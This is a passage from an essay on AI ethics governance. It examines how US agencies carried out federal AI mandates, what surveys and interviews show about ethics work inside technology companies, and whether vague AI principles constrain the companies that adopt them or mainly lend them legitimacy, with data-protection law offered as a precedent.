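Lawrence and colleagues blame these failures on a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders. Vague values cannot explain them, since a list of software is a concrete requirement. Unclear instructions made things worse. The 2020 order did not specify whether an agency without AI had to file an empty list, so a missing list was as hard to interpret as a missing audit report in New York. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee which agencies had to write plans and received no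 answer.

Deadlines helped in some cases. Under the two executive orders, agencies were more likely to complete tasks that had a date and a specific product. But the government met none of the four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. The White House budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months late.

### What happened to the federal requirements

Congress has since required the lists of AI systems by law, and the Biden administration told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish compliance plans. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, examines these newer duties. It describes the record under the three earlier laws as "weak and inconsistent".

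The Trump administration then rewrote the rules in an April 2025 memorandum, which still refers to the 2020 order and the AI in Government Act. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the memorandum replaced two categories of risky AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with a single "high-impact" category. Agencies had 365 days to introduce safeguards for such systems, including tests before use, continuous monitoring and human oversight. They must also disclose any exemptions they grant.

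Under these duties, an agency without the safeguards has to stop using the system, a consequence that the earlier duties mostly lacked. After the deadline of 3 April 2026, FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor, State and Veterans Affairs departments, NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

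This looks better than the 2022 result, but the two are not directly comparable because Lawrence and colleagues looked for evidence of each requirement, while FedScoop relied largely on what agencies told it.

Some agencies also reclassified systems instead of adding safeguards, so, like providers under the AI Act, they help decide which rules apply to them. Reclassifying may correct a genuine mistake, since a system that only sorts office mail does not need an impact assessment, or it may be a way to avoid the safeguards. FedScoop had earlier found that agencies differed in how thoroughly they decided which systems were high-impact.

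### What AI teams report about themselves

Private companies rarely publish enough for this kind of audit, so researchers ask their staff. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, collected 54 survey responses through social media and mailing lists and interviewed six people in the United Kingdom. Among survey respondents, 91% believed that designing AI products ethically was very important, but only 6% had used an external ethics audit.

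The survey also asked which principles the respondents' companies claimed to follow. Privacy and security came first, with 41%, and autonomy and solidarity last, with 7%. Dignity was near the bottom. Morley and colleagues point out that data protection law requires companies to spend money on privacy, while the more abstract principles take time and money without a clear return. If they are right, the values at the top of the list are there partly because of a law rather than a declaration of principles.

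Responsibility for ethics was unclear. About a quarter of respondents thought everyone involved in a product should be responsible for its ethics, and only 13% named the executive team. Fewer than two-thirds were confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think about ethical questions. Half said they would leave their job if a product's ethical implications made them uncomfortable, though saying this in a questionnaire is much easier than doing it.

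People who answer an ethics survey they find through a mailing list are probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues. Morley and colleagues also suspect that some participants did not fully understand the questions and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. One interviewee said, "we want to do the right thing, we just don't know ...".

For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited 276 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the rest through online forums. They left ethics out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people who care about it. About three-quarters of participants had experience developing AI.

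Of these experienced participants, 68% reported that they always or often considered ethics principles in their work. The answers about particular practices were less impressive:

- Among about 60 managers, 60% reported ethics training for staff and 60% reported ethics guidelines. Slightly fewer, 52%, reported regular audits of whether their systems complied.
- Among 34 analysts who write the requirements for AI systems, 56% always or often included ethics principles in those documents. Nearly a quarter rarely or never did.
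- Asked who was responsible for following the principles, 64% of managers named the development team and as many named upper management. Only 43% named an ethics committee, and the same share named the legal department. (They could choose several answers.)

The second figure matters most for turning values into something developers can build, because they can easily leave a principle out of the product if the requirements don't include it.

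Of the developers who replied, 64.5% said their company assessed the ethical risks and effects of its products. One described the security team's regular checks of software, and another wrote only "Peer reviews". Both practices are useful, but neither necessarily involves asking whom a system might harm. Respondents may have answered sincerely but counted different things as ethics assessments, so the question is a poor measure of whether companies carry them out.

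A survey that counted the ethics statements in scientific papers would include dishonest ones. One AI researcher called the ethics section "an annoyance at best" and admitted to lying in it by repeating the same two sentences saying there was no risk.

Baldwin and colleagues also examined what predicts ethical practice. Years of experience made little difference. People who knew more about AI laws and frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act, reported considering ethics more often. Each additional point of familiarity on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of about a third of a point on the scale measuring how often people considered ethics. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that teaching people about these laws and frameworks could improve practice.

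Teaching teams about the AI Act might make them take ethics more seriously, but the survey cannot show this. Someone who already cares about ethics has more reason to read the Act, and someone who wants to look conscientious may exaggerate both their knowledge of it and their concern for ethics. To test this, researchers would have to train some teams and not others, then compare the systems they build.

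### Friendly colleagues and no authority

Interviews show more clearly what happens between a principle and a product. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many refused, often because of a confidentiality agreement or legal advice. The study may therefore have missed both the harshest critics and satisfied employees who were not allowed to talk.

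The ethics workers met surprisingly little open hostility. Engineers and product managers tended to agree with their aims and offer help. The ethics workers had difficulty when a recommendation required a product team to give something up, because they could advise the team but usually could not make it act. A former ethics worker recalled that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if an ethical concern got in the way of a launch.

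Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support person by person. One of them tried to find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting any results. Another offered to help engineers make a better product and rarely mentioned "fairness" or "ethics", because these words, though they look good in policy documents, had become an obstacle in meetings with the people who had to act on them.

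A director at a large technology company, interviewed for contrast, had never consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems had never come up around a launch because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports similar problems among people whose main job is not ethics. Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They could easily identify inaccurate results, unfair decisions and systems that nobody could explain. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but lacked the authority, incentives or support to introduce, a situation the researchers call "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

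The university's announcement doesn't give the number of interviews, and the team plans a larger survey to test the findings. Engineers also have an obvious reason to blame their employer rather than themselves. Still, the result matches the Stanford interviews, which were with people in different jobs.

The studies disagree about the remedy. Morley and colleagues recommend measures including compulsory ethics courses for future engineers, and Baldwin and colleagues want training for every role. Vlasceanu thinks that more training for individuals will not make the difference and that companies have to change the conditions in which people work. In Baldwin's survey, a person's role explained about 3% of the variation in familiarity with ethics principles but 15.5% of the variation in how often people considered them. This gives Vlasceanu modest support, because practice depended more on the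 job than knowledge did, but most of the variation was still between people in the same role.

Training and authority can also depend on each other. An engineer with the power to stop a launch won't know which one to stop if they can't recognise a biased dataset. Training engineers will probably change little, though, if the director who never consulted the fairness team also decides what goes on sale.

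### What companies reward, and when they ask

Many technology companies set their teams' goals using a few numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and promote people who improve them. An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that including a fairness number among the company's main goals "would have just changed everything". The company would also have faced the problem of choosing a measure of fairness. When one interviewee recommended fairness tools, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

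A former intern described an unequal burden of proof. His team studied whether to slow down parts of a platform to prevent harm. To convince the company, the team had to show that doing nothing would cost more money than the slowdown. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. Without it, the company kept pursuing more user activity.

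Some product teams also assumed that making a model fairer would always make it less accurate. One ethics worker often heard this objection but had not found it true in practice. That is one person's experience, and the hiring example shows that measures of fairness and accuracy can conflict. But a company can test the objection on its own product before using it as a reason to do nothing.

If reviewers raise an ethical concern about an idea before anyone has built it, the team can easily change direction. If they find a problem after the team has trained the model and announced a release date, they are asking for a delay. Product teams often came to the ethics workers at this late stage. In Baldwin's survey, the three AI ethicists with development experience reported evaluating systems at particular milestones or after an incident, and none reported doing so before deployment. Three people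 are too few to establish a trend.

Frequent reorganisations made the work even harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months. An ethics worker who relies on personal relationships loses much of her influence whenever the company moves her contacts to other teams, whereas a compulsory review would stay in place.

This leaves individuals to take the risk of raising concerns. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left it because he expected to find a problem shortly before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Several interviewees also mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. According to Baldwin and colleagues, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) found that people from marginalised groups report ethical concerns about software more often than others. If so, companies without a formal procedure rely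 most on warnings from people who may have the most to lose by speaking up.

### When principles changed something

Ethics work did sometimes have an effect. Ali and colleagues' interviewees reported good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, when their suggestions could shape the product. Some also succeeded later by finding allies or presenting an ethical problem as a quality defect. The study keeps people and companies anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what changed or whether users benefited, but the accounts are some evidence that not every corporate ethics team is ineffective.

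The results were also uneven. Ethics workers put more effort into product teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that did not. This was a sensible use of their time, but it meant the teams most in need of review could be the least likely to get it.

Morley and colleagues describe a more regular procedure at Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports start-ups. Its ethics framework interprets five principles in seven more practical statements and then turns these into questions, for example whether the training data suit the intended use. The last level consists of technical tools, such as software for finding bias in data. Members of an independent ethics committee discuss each company's answers to the questions with it, and companies are encouraged to revisit the questions at several stages of development.

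This resembles van de Poel's hierarchy but adds an outsider who can ask follow-up questions. Morley and colleagues, who describe the framework as one of their own, do not report what happened to the products, so this is an example of a changed process rather than proof of better AI.

The same order can lead to real planning in one public agency and an empty form in another. The Department of Health and Human Services produced a detailed plan, which Lawrence and colleagues connect with its substantial earlier work on an AI strategy. The department also had a handbook on trustworthy AI, and its Food and Drug Administration had an action plan for medical devices that use AI. The order gave the department a reason to publish, but much of the content came from work its staff were already doing.

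### Who checks from outside

Outside checks could help with several of these problems. Ethics workers who can point to an inspector no longer have to rely on personal influence to persuade product managers, and managers may give a legal deadline as much weight as a launch date. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on the 25 interviews, argues that regulation could give managers a reason to prioritise ethics and protect the people who raise concerns. Some of Morley's interviewees wanted enforceable standards, and several suggested compulsory insurance against ethical harm, since insurers would have their own reasons to examine products.

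Outside auditors have much the same problem as in-house ethics teams, because a client with no duty to act on their recommendations can ignore them. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors by Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which 80% reported that they had made recommendations that were not implemented.

The job market suggests that companies are responding more to rules than to principles. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible technology workforce. Roles focused on ethics, such as AI ethicists and algorithm auditors, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical compliance jobs came to dominate. Donig thinks the field has largely disappeared. Because these figures are shares, they do not by themselves show how many ethicists lost their jobs. A compliance officer backed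 by a law may also achieve more than an ethicist without one, though she has less reason to ask about harms the law does not mention.

The Manchester researchers warn of "compliance theatre", in which an organisation signals commitment to its principles without consistently acting on them. They want regulators to check whether staff follow the safeguards. At a company that sells hiring software, for example, an inspector could ask for every change the ethics team had requested, when it was requested, and who accepted or refused it. If most requests came in the last week before a launch and the same product manager refused them all, the inspector would learn more from that record than from the company's principles. The company might respond by giving the ethics team more power, or it might tell the team to stop putting requests in writing.

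## Do vague values constrain or legitimise?

A company that tells its ethics team to stop putting requests in writing still benefits when customers and lawmakers read its published principles. Critics think such principles do little else. They call this ethics washing and suspect it also helps companies avoid regulation. Other scholars think even an insincere promise limits what the company that made it can do later. Much of the best evidence for both views comes from outside AI.

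### The case that principles mainly legitimise

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) describes a conference panel on which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. The company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, but she blamed the British government for that. Ethics was useful to her partly because it was separate from the law.

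Wagner made a similar complaint about the European Commission's plan to base its ethics guidelines on the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission did not simply call for applying it to digital technology. He feared that guidelines would create only "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could claim in court. The Commission had hinted at stricter rules if voluntary ones failed, so these rights might become enforceable only after companies had violated them often and publicly. He was too pessimistic on this point, since the Commission proposed a law less than three years later.

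The expert group's four principles closely resemble those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that such principles constrain practice more in medicine because medicine has institutions that AI development lacks.

| Medicine | AI development |
|---|---|
| Doctors must put their patients' interests first | Companies owe their main duty to shareholders |
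| A long history of codes and scandals has shaped ideas of a good doctor | Developers come from many fields and share no such history |
| Ethics committees and professional bodies turn principles into rules for ordinary cases | Methods exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities |
| A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can sue | Developers rarely need a licence, and a professional body can do little more than expel them |

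Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of workplace codes of conduct, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture, which may explain why experiments with codes have had mixed results.

Medicine did not always have these protections. The Nuremberg Code set out the principle of voluntary consent in 1947, after Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners. Yet until 1972, the US Public Health Service continued to leave Black men with syphilis untreated in its Tuskegee study. Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974. This history supports Mittelstadt's view that principles need institutions, but it also shows that institutions can come decades after the principles.

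*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) is harsher, calling AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because almost anyone can claim to follow them; even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because technology companies and computing courses pay little attention to ethics. Munn cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI. All the participants considered ethics important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. An example of toothlessness is the outside council Google announced in 2019, which was to review the company's AI projects but had no power to stop them.

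Munn also thinks principles do harm, because they divert money and staff from more useful work such as audits. This would be true if companies spent a fixed amount on responsible behaviour. But a company that closes its ethics programme may keep the money instead of spending it on audits.

### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Sociologists had an explanation for such behaviour long before companies published AI principles. In *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them to. A school or company that looks the way people think it should finds it easier to get money and support. If the official structure conflicts with the daily work, the organisation can decouple them, keeping the structure without making the work follow it.

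Meyer and Rowan describe signs of decoupling such as ambiguous goals, missing data on results, and inspections that have become ceremonial. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat but avoid figures on how many they cure. A technology company would be doing much the same if it reported how many employees had completed ethics training but not how many products had changed as a result.

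According to Meyer and Rowan, decoupled organisations depend on the good faith of people inside and outside them, who overlook anomalies and assume that the structure works. Decoupling therefore does not require cynical managers. This explanation fits the friendly engineers whom ethics workers met at technology companies better than a theory of deliberate deception does.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a related problem where the rules were binding. In *Working Law* (2016), she studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that prohibited discrimination in general terms. Employers wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises her theory that such measures appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to reduce it, and that they change how judges interpret compliance. Judges began to accept a grievance procedure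 as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without checking whether the procedure worked. Such symbolic compliance lets regulated organisations influence what the law means.

*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's work to financial regulation, identifies three of the factors behind symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for organisations. The AI Act has all three, since it sets no threshold for "acceptable" risk and consultants help write its standards. If Edelman is right, turning a value into a binding duty only moves the problem to a later stage.

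### The case that promises constrain their authors

The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". In public debate, people who want something for themselves usually have to argue as if they wanted it for everyone. This limits them in two ways. If they drop an argument as soon as it stops suiting them, they look like opportunists. A software company that demands transparency from a larger rival, for example, will find it awkward to keep its own methods secret. They also have to concede something, because people are unlikely to believe them if their idea of the common good matches their own interests perfectly.

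Frank Schimmelfennig, a political scientist, used the EU's eastern enlargement to show how opponents can exploit this. Some member states expected to lose money or influence if poorer countries joined. But the European Community had presented itself for decades as a project for all of democratic Europe, and supporters of enlargement kept reminding the reluctant governments of it. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. The reluctant governments could not reject the newcomers outright without damaging their own credibility, and eight countries from Central and Eastern Europe joined in 2004. Self-interest still affected the terms. Farmers in the new member states at first received lower direct payments than farmers elsewhere, and workers from those states had to wait years for full access to some labour markets.

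Rights groups used similar tactics on the AI Act when they demanded that "human-centric" have practical meaning. In the assessment published by Amnesty International, the coalition says it persuaded lawmakers to make deployers as well as providers register high-risk systems, although the final duty covers only public bodies and those acting for them. It also got the accessibility requirement it wanted, but only for high-risk systems. It failed to stop European companies from exporting systems that are illegal in the EU, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone has equal dignity. Campaigners benefit from claiming credit, so their account is weak evidence of what changed lawmakers' minds, but it does show that they found the official language useful.

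Not every company uses ethics to avoid legislation. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) cites research by de Laat, who found ten European and American companies that formally supported legislation on high-risk AI. But supporting a law in principle commits a company to little. When the European Parliament toughened the AI Act in 2023, an industry association warned of "potentially disastrous consequences" for the European economy.

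Defenders of ethical guidelines accuse Munn of cherry-picking. Some guidelines already contain detailed requirements, and one set has more than 70. One of these requires developers to balance accuracy against explainability according to the use, with more weight on explanations in policing than in healthcare. The defenders also think a vague word such as "fairness" is appropriate at the top of a document. Since measures of fairness can conflict, the guideline should require developers to choose one and disclose their choice. The defenders consider it unfair to criticise guidelines for lacking enforcement, because that is a job for laws, contracts or certification.

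This is a good answer to the claim that guidelines are inherently useless. But it does not show that companies follow the better guidelines, and a company free to choose its guidelines can choose undemanding ones.

### From the 1980 privacy guidelines to a court order

The best precedent for soft law becoming hard law is also from the OECD. In 1980 its member governments adopted non-binding privacy guidelines with eight principles. One was that personal data should be relevant to the purposes for which they are used, and "relevant" is about as vague as "fair".

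The word "relevant" then appeared in several binding texts. A convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981 required data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive". The EU used the same phrase in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required every member state to have an independent authority and to let people go to court. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, still requires data to be relevant and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

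By then judges had applied the word to search engines, which nobody could have had in mind in 1980. A Spanish man found that a Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property to recover social security debts, which he had settled long ago. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority, which ordered Google to remove the links. Google challenged the order, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand the removal of search results that are inadequate, no longer relevant or excessive, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding them.

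The OECD's share of the credit is much harder to determine. The German state of Hesse had passed a data protection law in 1970 and Sweden in 1973. The Council of Europe was drafting its convention while the OECD was writing its guidelines, and the preamble of the 1995 directive refers to the convention. The OECD's members also had a commercial motive, because they feared that conflicting national laws would obstruct cross-border data flows.

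The preamble of Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites the OECD's recommendation, which is more direct evidence of influence. But the United States endorsed the same guidelines and four decades later still had no general federal privacy law for companies. The guidelines gave useful wording to governments that were ready to legislate, but seem to have done much less to persuade reluctant governments.

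The AI Act's origins are just as hard to separate. Smuha and Yeung stress the public's growing distrust of technology companies, especially after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over alleged manipulation of voters through targeted political messages. The EU might well have passed a law even if there had been no ethics guidelines, but it would probably have been a different one, since several of the Act's articles follow the expert group's list.

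Judges could still give the Act's open terms more specific meaning. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* proposes interpreting the Act in light of the EU's founding values, such as human dignity, which are listed in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union. The proposal is modest because the EU's powers over fundamental rights would remain limited. Courts cannot yet try this approach on the high-risk duties, which do not apply yet.

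### What each view predicts

Both theories can explain almost any outcome after the fact. A sceptic can call a weak code ineffective and a strict one better cover, while an optimist can say that campaigners will be able to use any broken promise later. Testing the theories requires deciding in advance what each predicts.

| | If values mainly legitimise | If values constrain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The value words stay and the duties disappear | Duties become firmer, and people quote earlier drafts to demand this |
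| Budgets | Money goes to publications and general training | Money goes to changing products and to staff who can stop a launch |
| Enforcement | Organisations choose their own checkers and hide poor results | Organisations accept outside inspection and publish poor results |
| Behaviour under pressure | They drop or reinterpret the value when it becomes expensive | They give something up, or pay a visible price for backing down |

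The red lines support both views, because the expert group softened them but lawmakers later turned some into bans. Article 4a supports the first view, because negotiators kept its principles and removed its duties. Local Law 144 has a precise formula, but its enforcement also supports the first view.

The fight over the red lines is also difficult for sceptics to explain. Industry representatives reportedly worked hard to remove two words from non-binding guidelines, probably because they expected somebody to use such language against them later.

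There is little evidence on budgets, because companies seldom publish what they spend on ethics. The shift from ethics jobs to compliance jobs suggests that companies spend more readily on legal duties than on principles, which favours the first view.

In 2018 Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The company decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A year later, Mittelstadt saw some cause for hope in the protests, though he warned that employees who speak up often suffer serious personal consequences. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, though its revised principles still promised "responsible" development.

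The pledge was specific enough that Google had to delete it in public, and newspapers reported the change. Google could keep the word "responsible" because it was compatible with both the old policy and the new one. This suggests that vague promises last longer partly because they are easier to keep.

### Why the same words can do both

Values that legitimise a company can also constrain it. Principles improve a company's reputation only if people care about them, and those same people can embarrass the company for breaking them. A company that has never claimed to be ethical has little to lose from an accusation of hypocrisy. But outsiders can apply this pressure only if they know what the company does, and decoupling stated values from practice keeps that information from them.

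They also have to agree, at least roughly, on what the company promised. Green describes the main dispute in technology ethics as being over what ethics involves and who may define it. An applicant can hold a hiring firm to a demanding interpretation of the "fairness" it promises only if someone other than the firm has the power to interpret the word.

Whether vague values constrain or legitimise can also depend on when they are assessed. As Mittelstadt observes, voluntary commitments give policymakers a reason not to regulate. Years later, the same commitments may provide the text of a law. A historian could then reasonably conclude that the principles worked, but people harmed before the law passed would have good reason to disagree.

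Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns critics of ethics washing against reducing ethics to company boards and public relations, a mistake she calls ethics bashing. She defends moral philosophy as a way of questioning any practice, including self-regulation. Anyone who calls a company's fairness policy a sham needs some idea of what real fairness would require.

In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) adds that criticism of AI can obscure people's responsibility for the values these systems embody. For example, an employer should not be able to blame only its hiring software if the software learned from ten years of the employer's own biased decisions.

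### What seems to tip the balance

The Spanish case had four features that most AI principles lack. Under the law, whoever decides why and how to process personal data had to comply, and the Court found that this included Google. The authority had a test to apply, which was whether the links were still relevant after so many years. An outside body could investigate without Google's permission. The man had a remedy, because the authority could order Google to remove the links.

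If any one of these is missing, the others are much less useful. Without a named duty-holder, the search engine and the newspaper could each have sent him to the other. Without a test, Google could have agreed that relevance was important and kept the links. If the authority had lacked the power to issue orders, it could not have made Google remove them.

The outside checker also has to check the right thing. Smuha and Yeung recall that the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade that EU law required. About 40,000 women in France received them. The implants had the CE marking, and a reputable German inspection body had certified them. But PIP had chosen a procedure under which the inspectors audited its quality management and did not have to examine any implants. Defenders of guidelines have cited the CE marking as an example of how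 companies can enforce standards on themselves, and this case seriously weakens that argument.

Self-assessment may be weaker still. Smuha and Yeung cite Larson and Jordan's comparison of toy safety in the United States, which requires independent testing, and the EU, where manufacturers certify most toys themselves. Over two years, safety recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. The number of recalls also depends on how hard authorities look for dangerous toys, so the true difference in safety could be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for self-assessment to look like a safe choice for hiring software.

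Wagner proposes six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously. They include early participation by outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. A reader could use them to judge a code as soon as a company publishes it, but none of them gives a harmed person a remedy.

Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. An engineer who could lose her licence would have a strong reason to refuse a dangerous order, and her manager would have to take the refusal seriously. This might give engineers some of the authority they told researchers they lack. But Mittelstadt recognises that large teams build these systems and a failure can seldom be traced to one person, so a licensing board would often struggle to decide whom to punish.

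The four conditions may also be partly a result of political will. A government that cares about a value is more likely to give it an inspector, a budget and a remedy, and might have protected it fairly well without them. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of political will.

### The danger of a precise rule too early

One reasonable argument for leaving values vague for a while is that an early measure may be bad and hard to change. Sweden's 1973 law required a permit for each computerised register of personal data. This was manageable when few organisations had a computer, but not when every office did. Sweden relaxed the rule and finally replaced the law in 1998. The OECD's vaguer principle that data should be relevant did not need to be relaxed or replaced.

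The AI Act may already contain a measure of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). A company can check this easily, but the number is a poor measure of the harm a model might do. Smuha and Yeung call the threshold rather arbitrary and note that the industry is moving towards smaller, more capable models, which may fall below it. The Commission can change the threshold, but companies that have planned around the current one will have a reason to defend it.

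Mittelstadt worries that developers will simplify difficult ethical debates until they have something a computer can calculate. Lawmakers would have done the same if they had written one formula for fair hiring into the AI Act. They would have imposed one measure of fairness while people still disagreed about whether to compare selection rates or error rates.

This is a strong objection to fixing a number too early, but a poor reason to leave everything else open. Lawmakers can name the person responsible, let an outsider inspect the system and give people a remedy while keeping the measure open to revision. European data protection law handled "relevant" in roughly this way, so the word could later apply to technology its drafters had never seen.

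The drawback of leaving judges to define vague values is uncertainty. Google could not have known for sure in 2010 that it would have to remove accurate links to a lawful newspaper page, and a smaller company might not have been able to afford to fight the case. The man who complained also waited four years for the Court's ruling. If a rejected job applicant had to wait that long for judges to decide what "fair" means, the ruling would come too late to get her the job, though it might help the next applicant.
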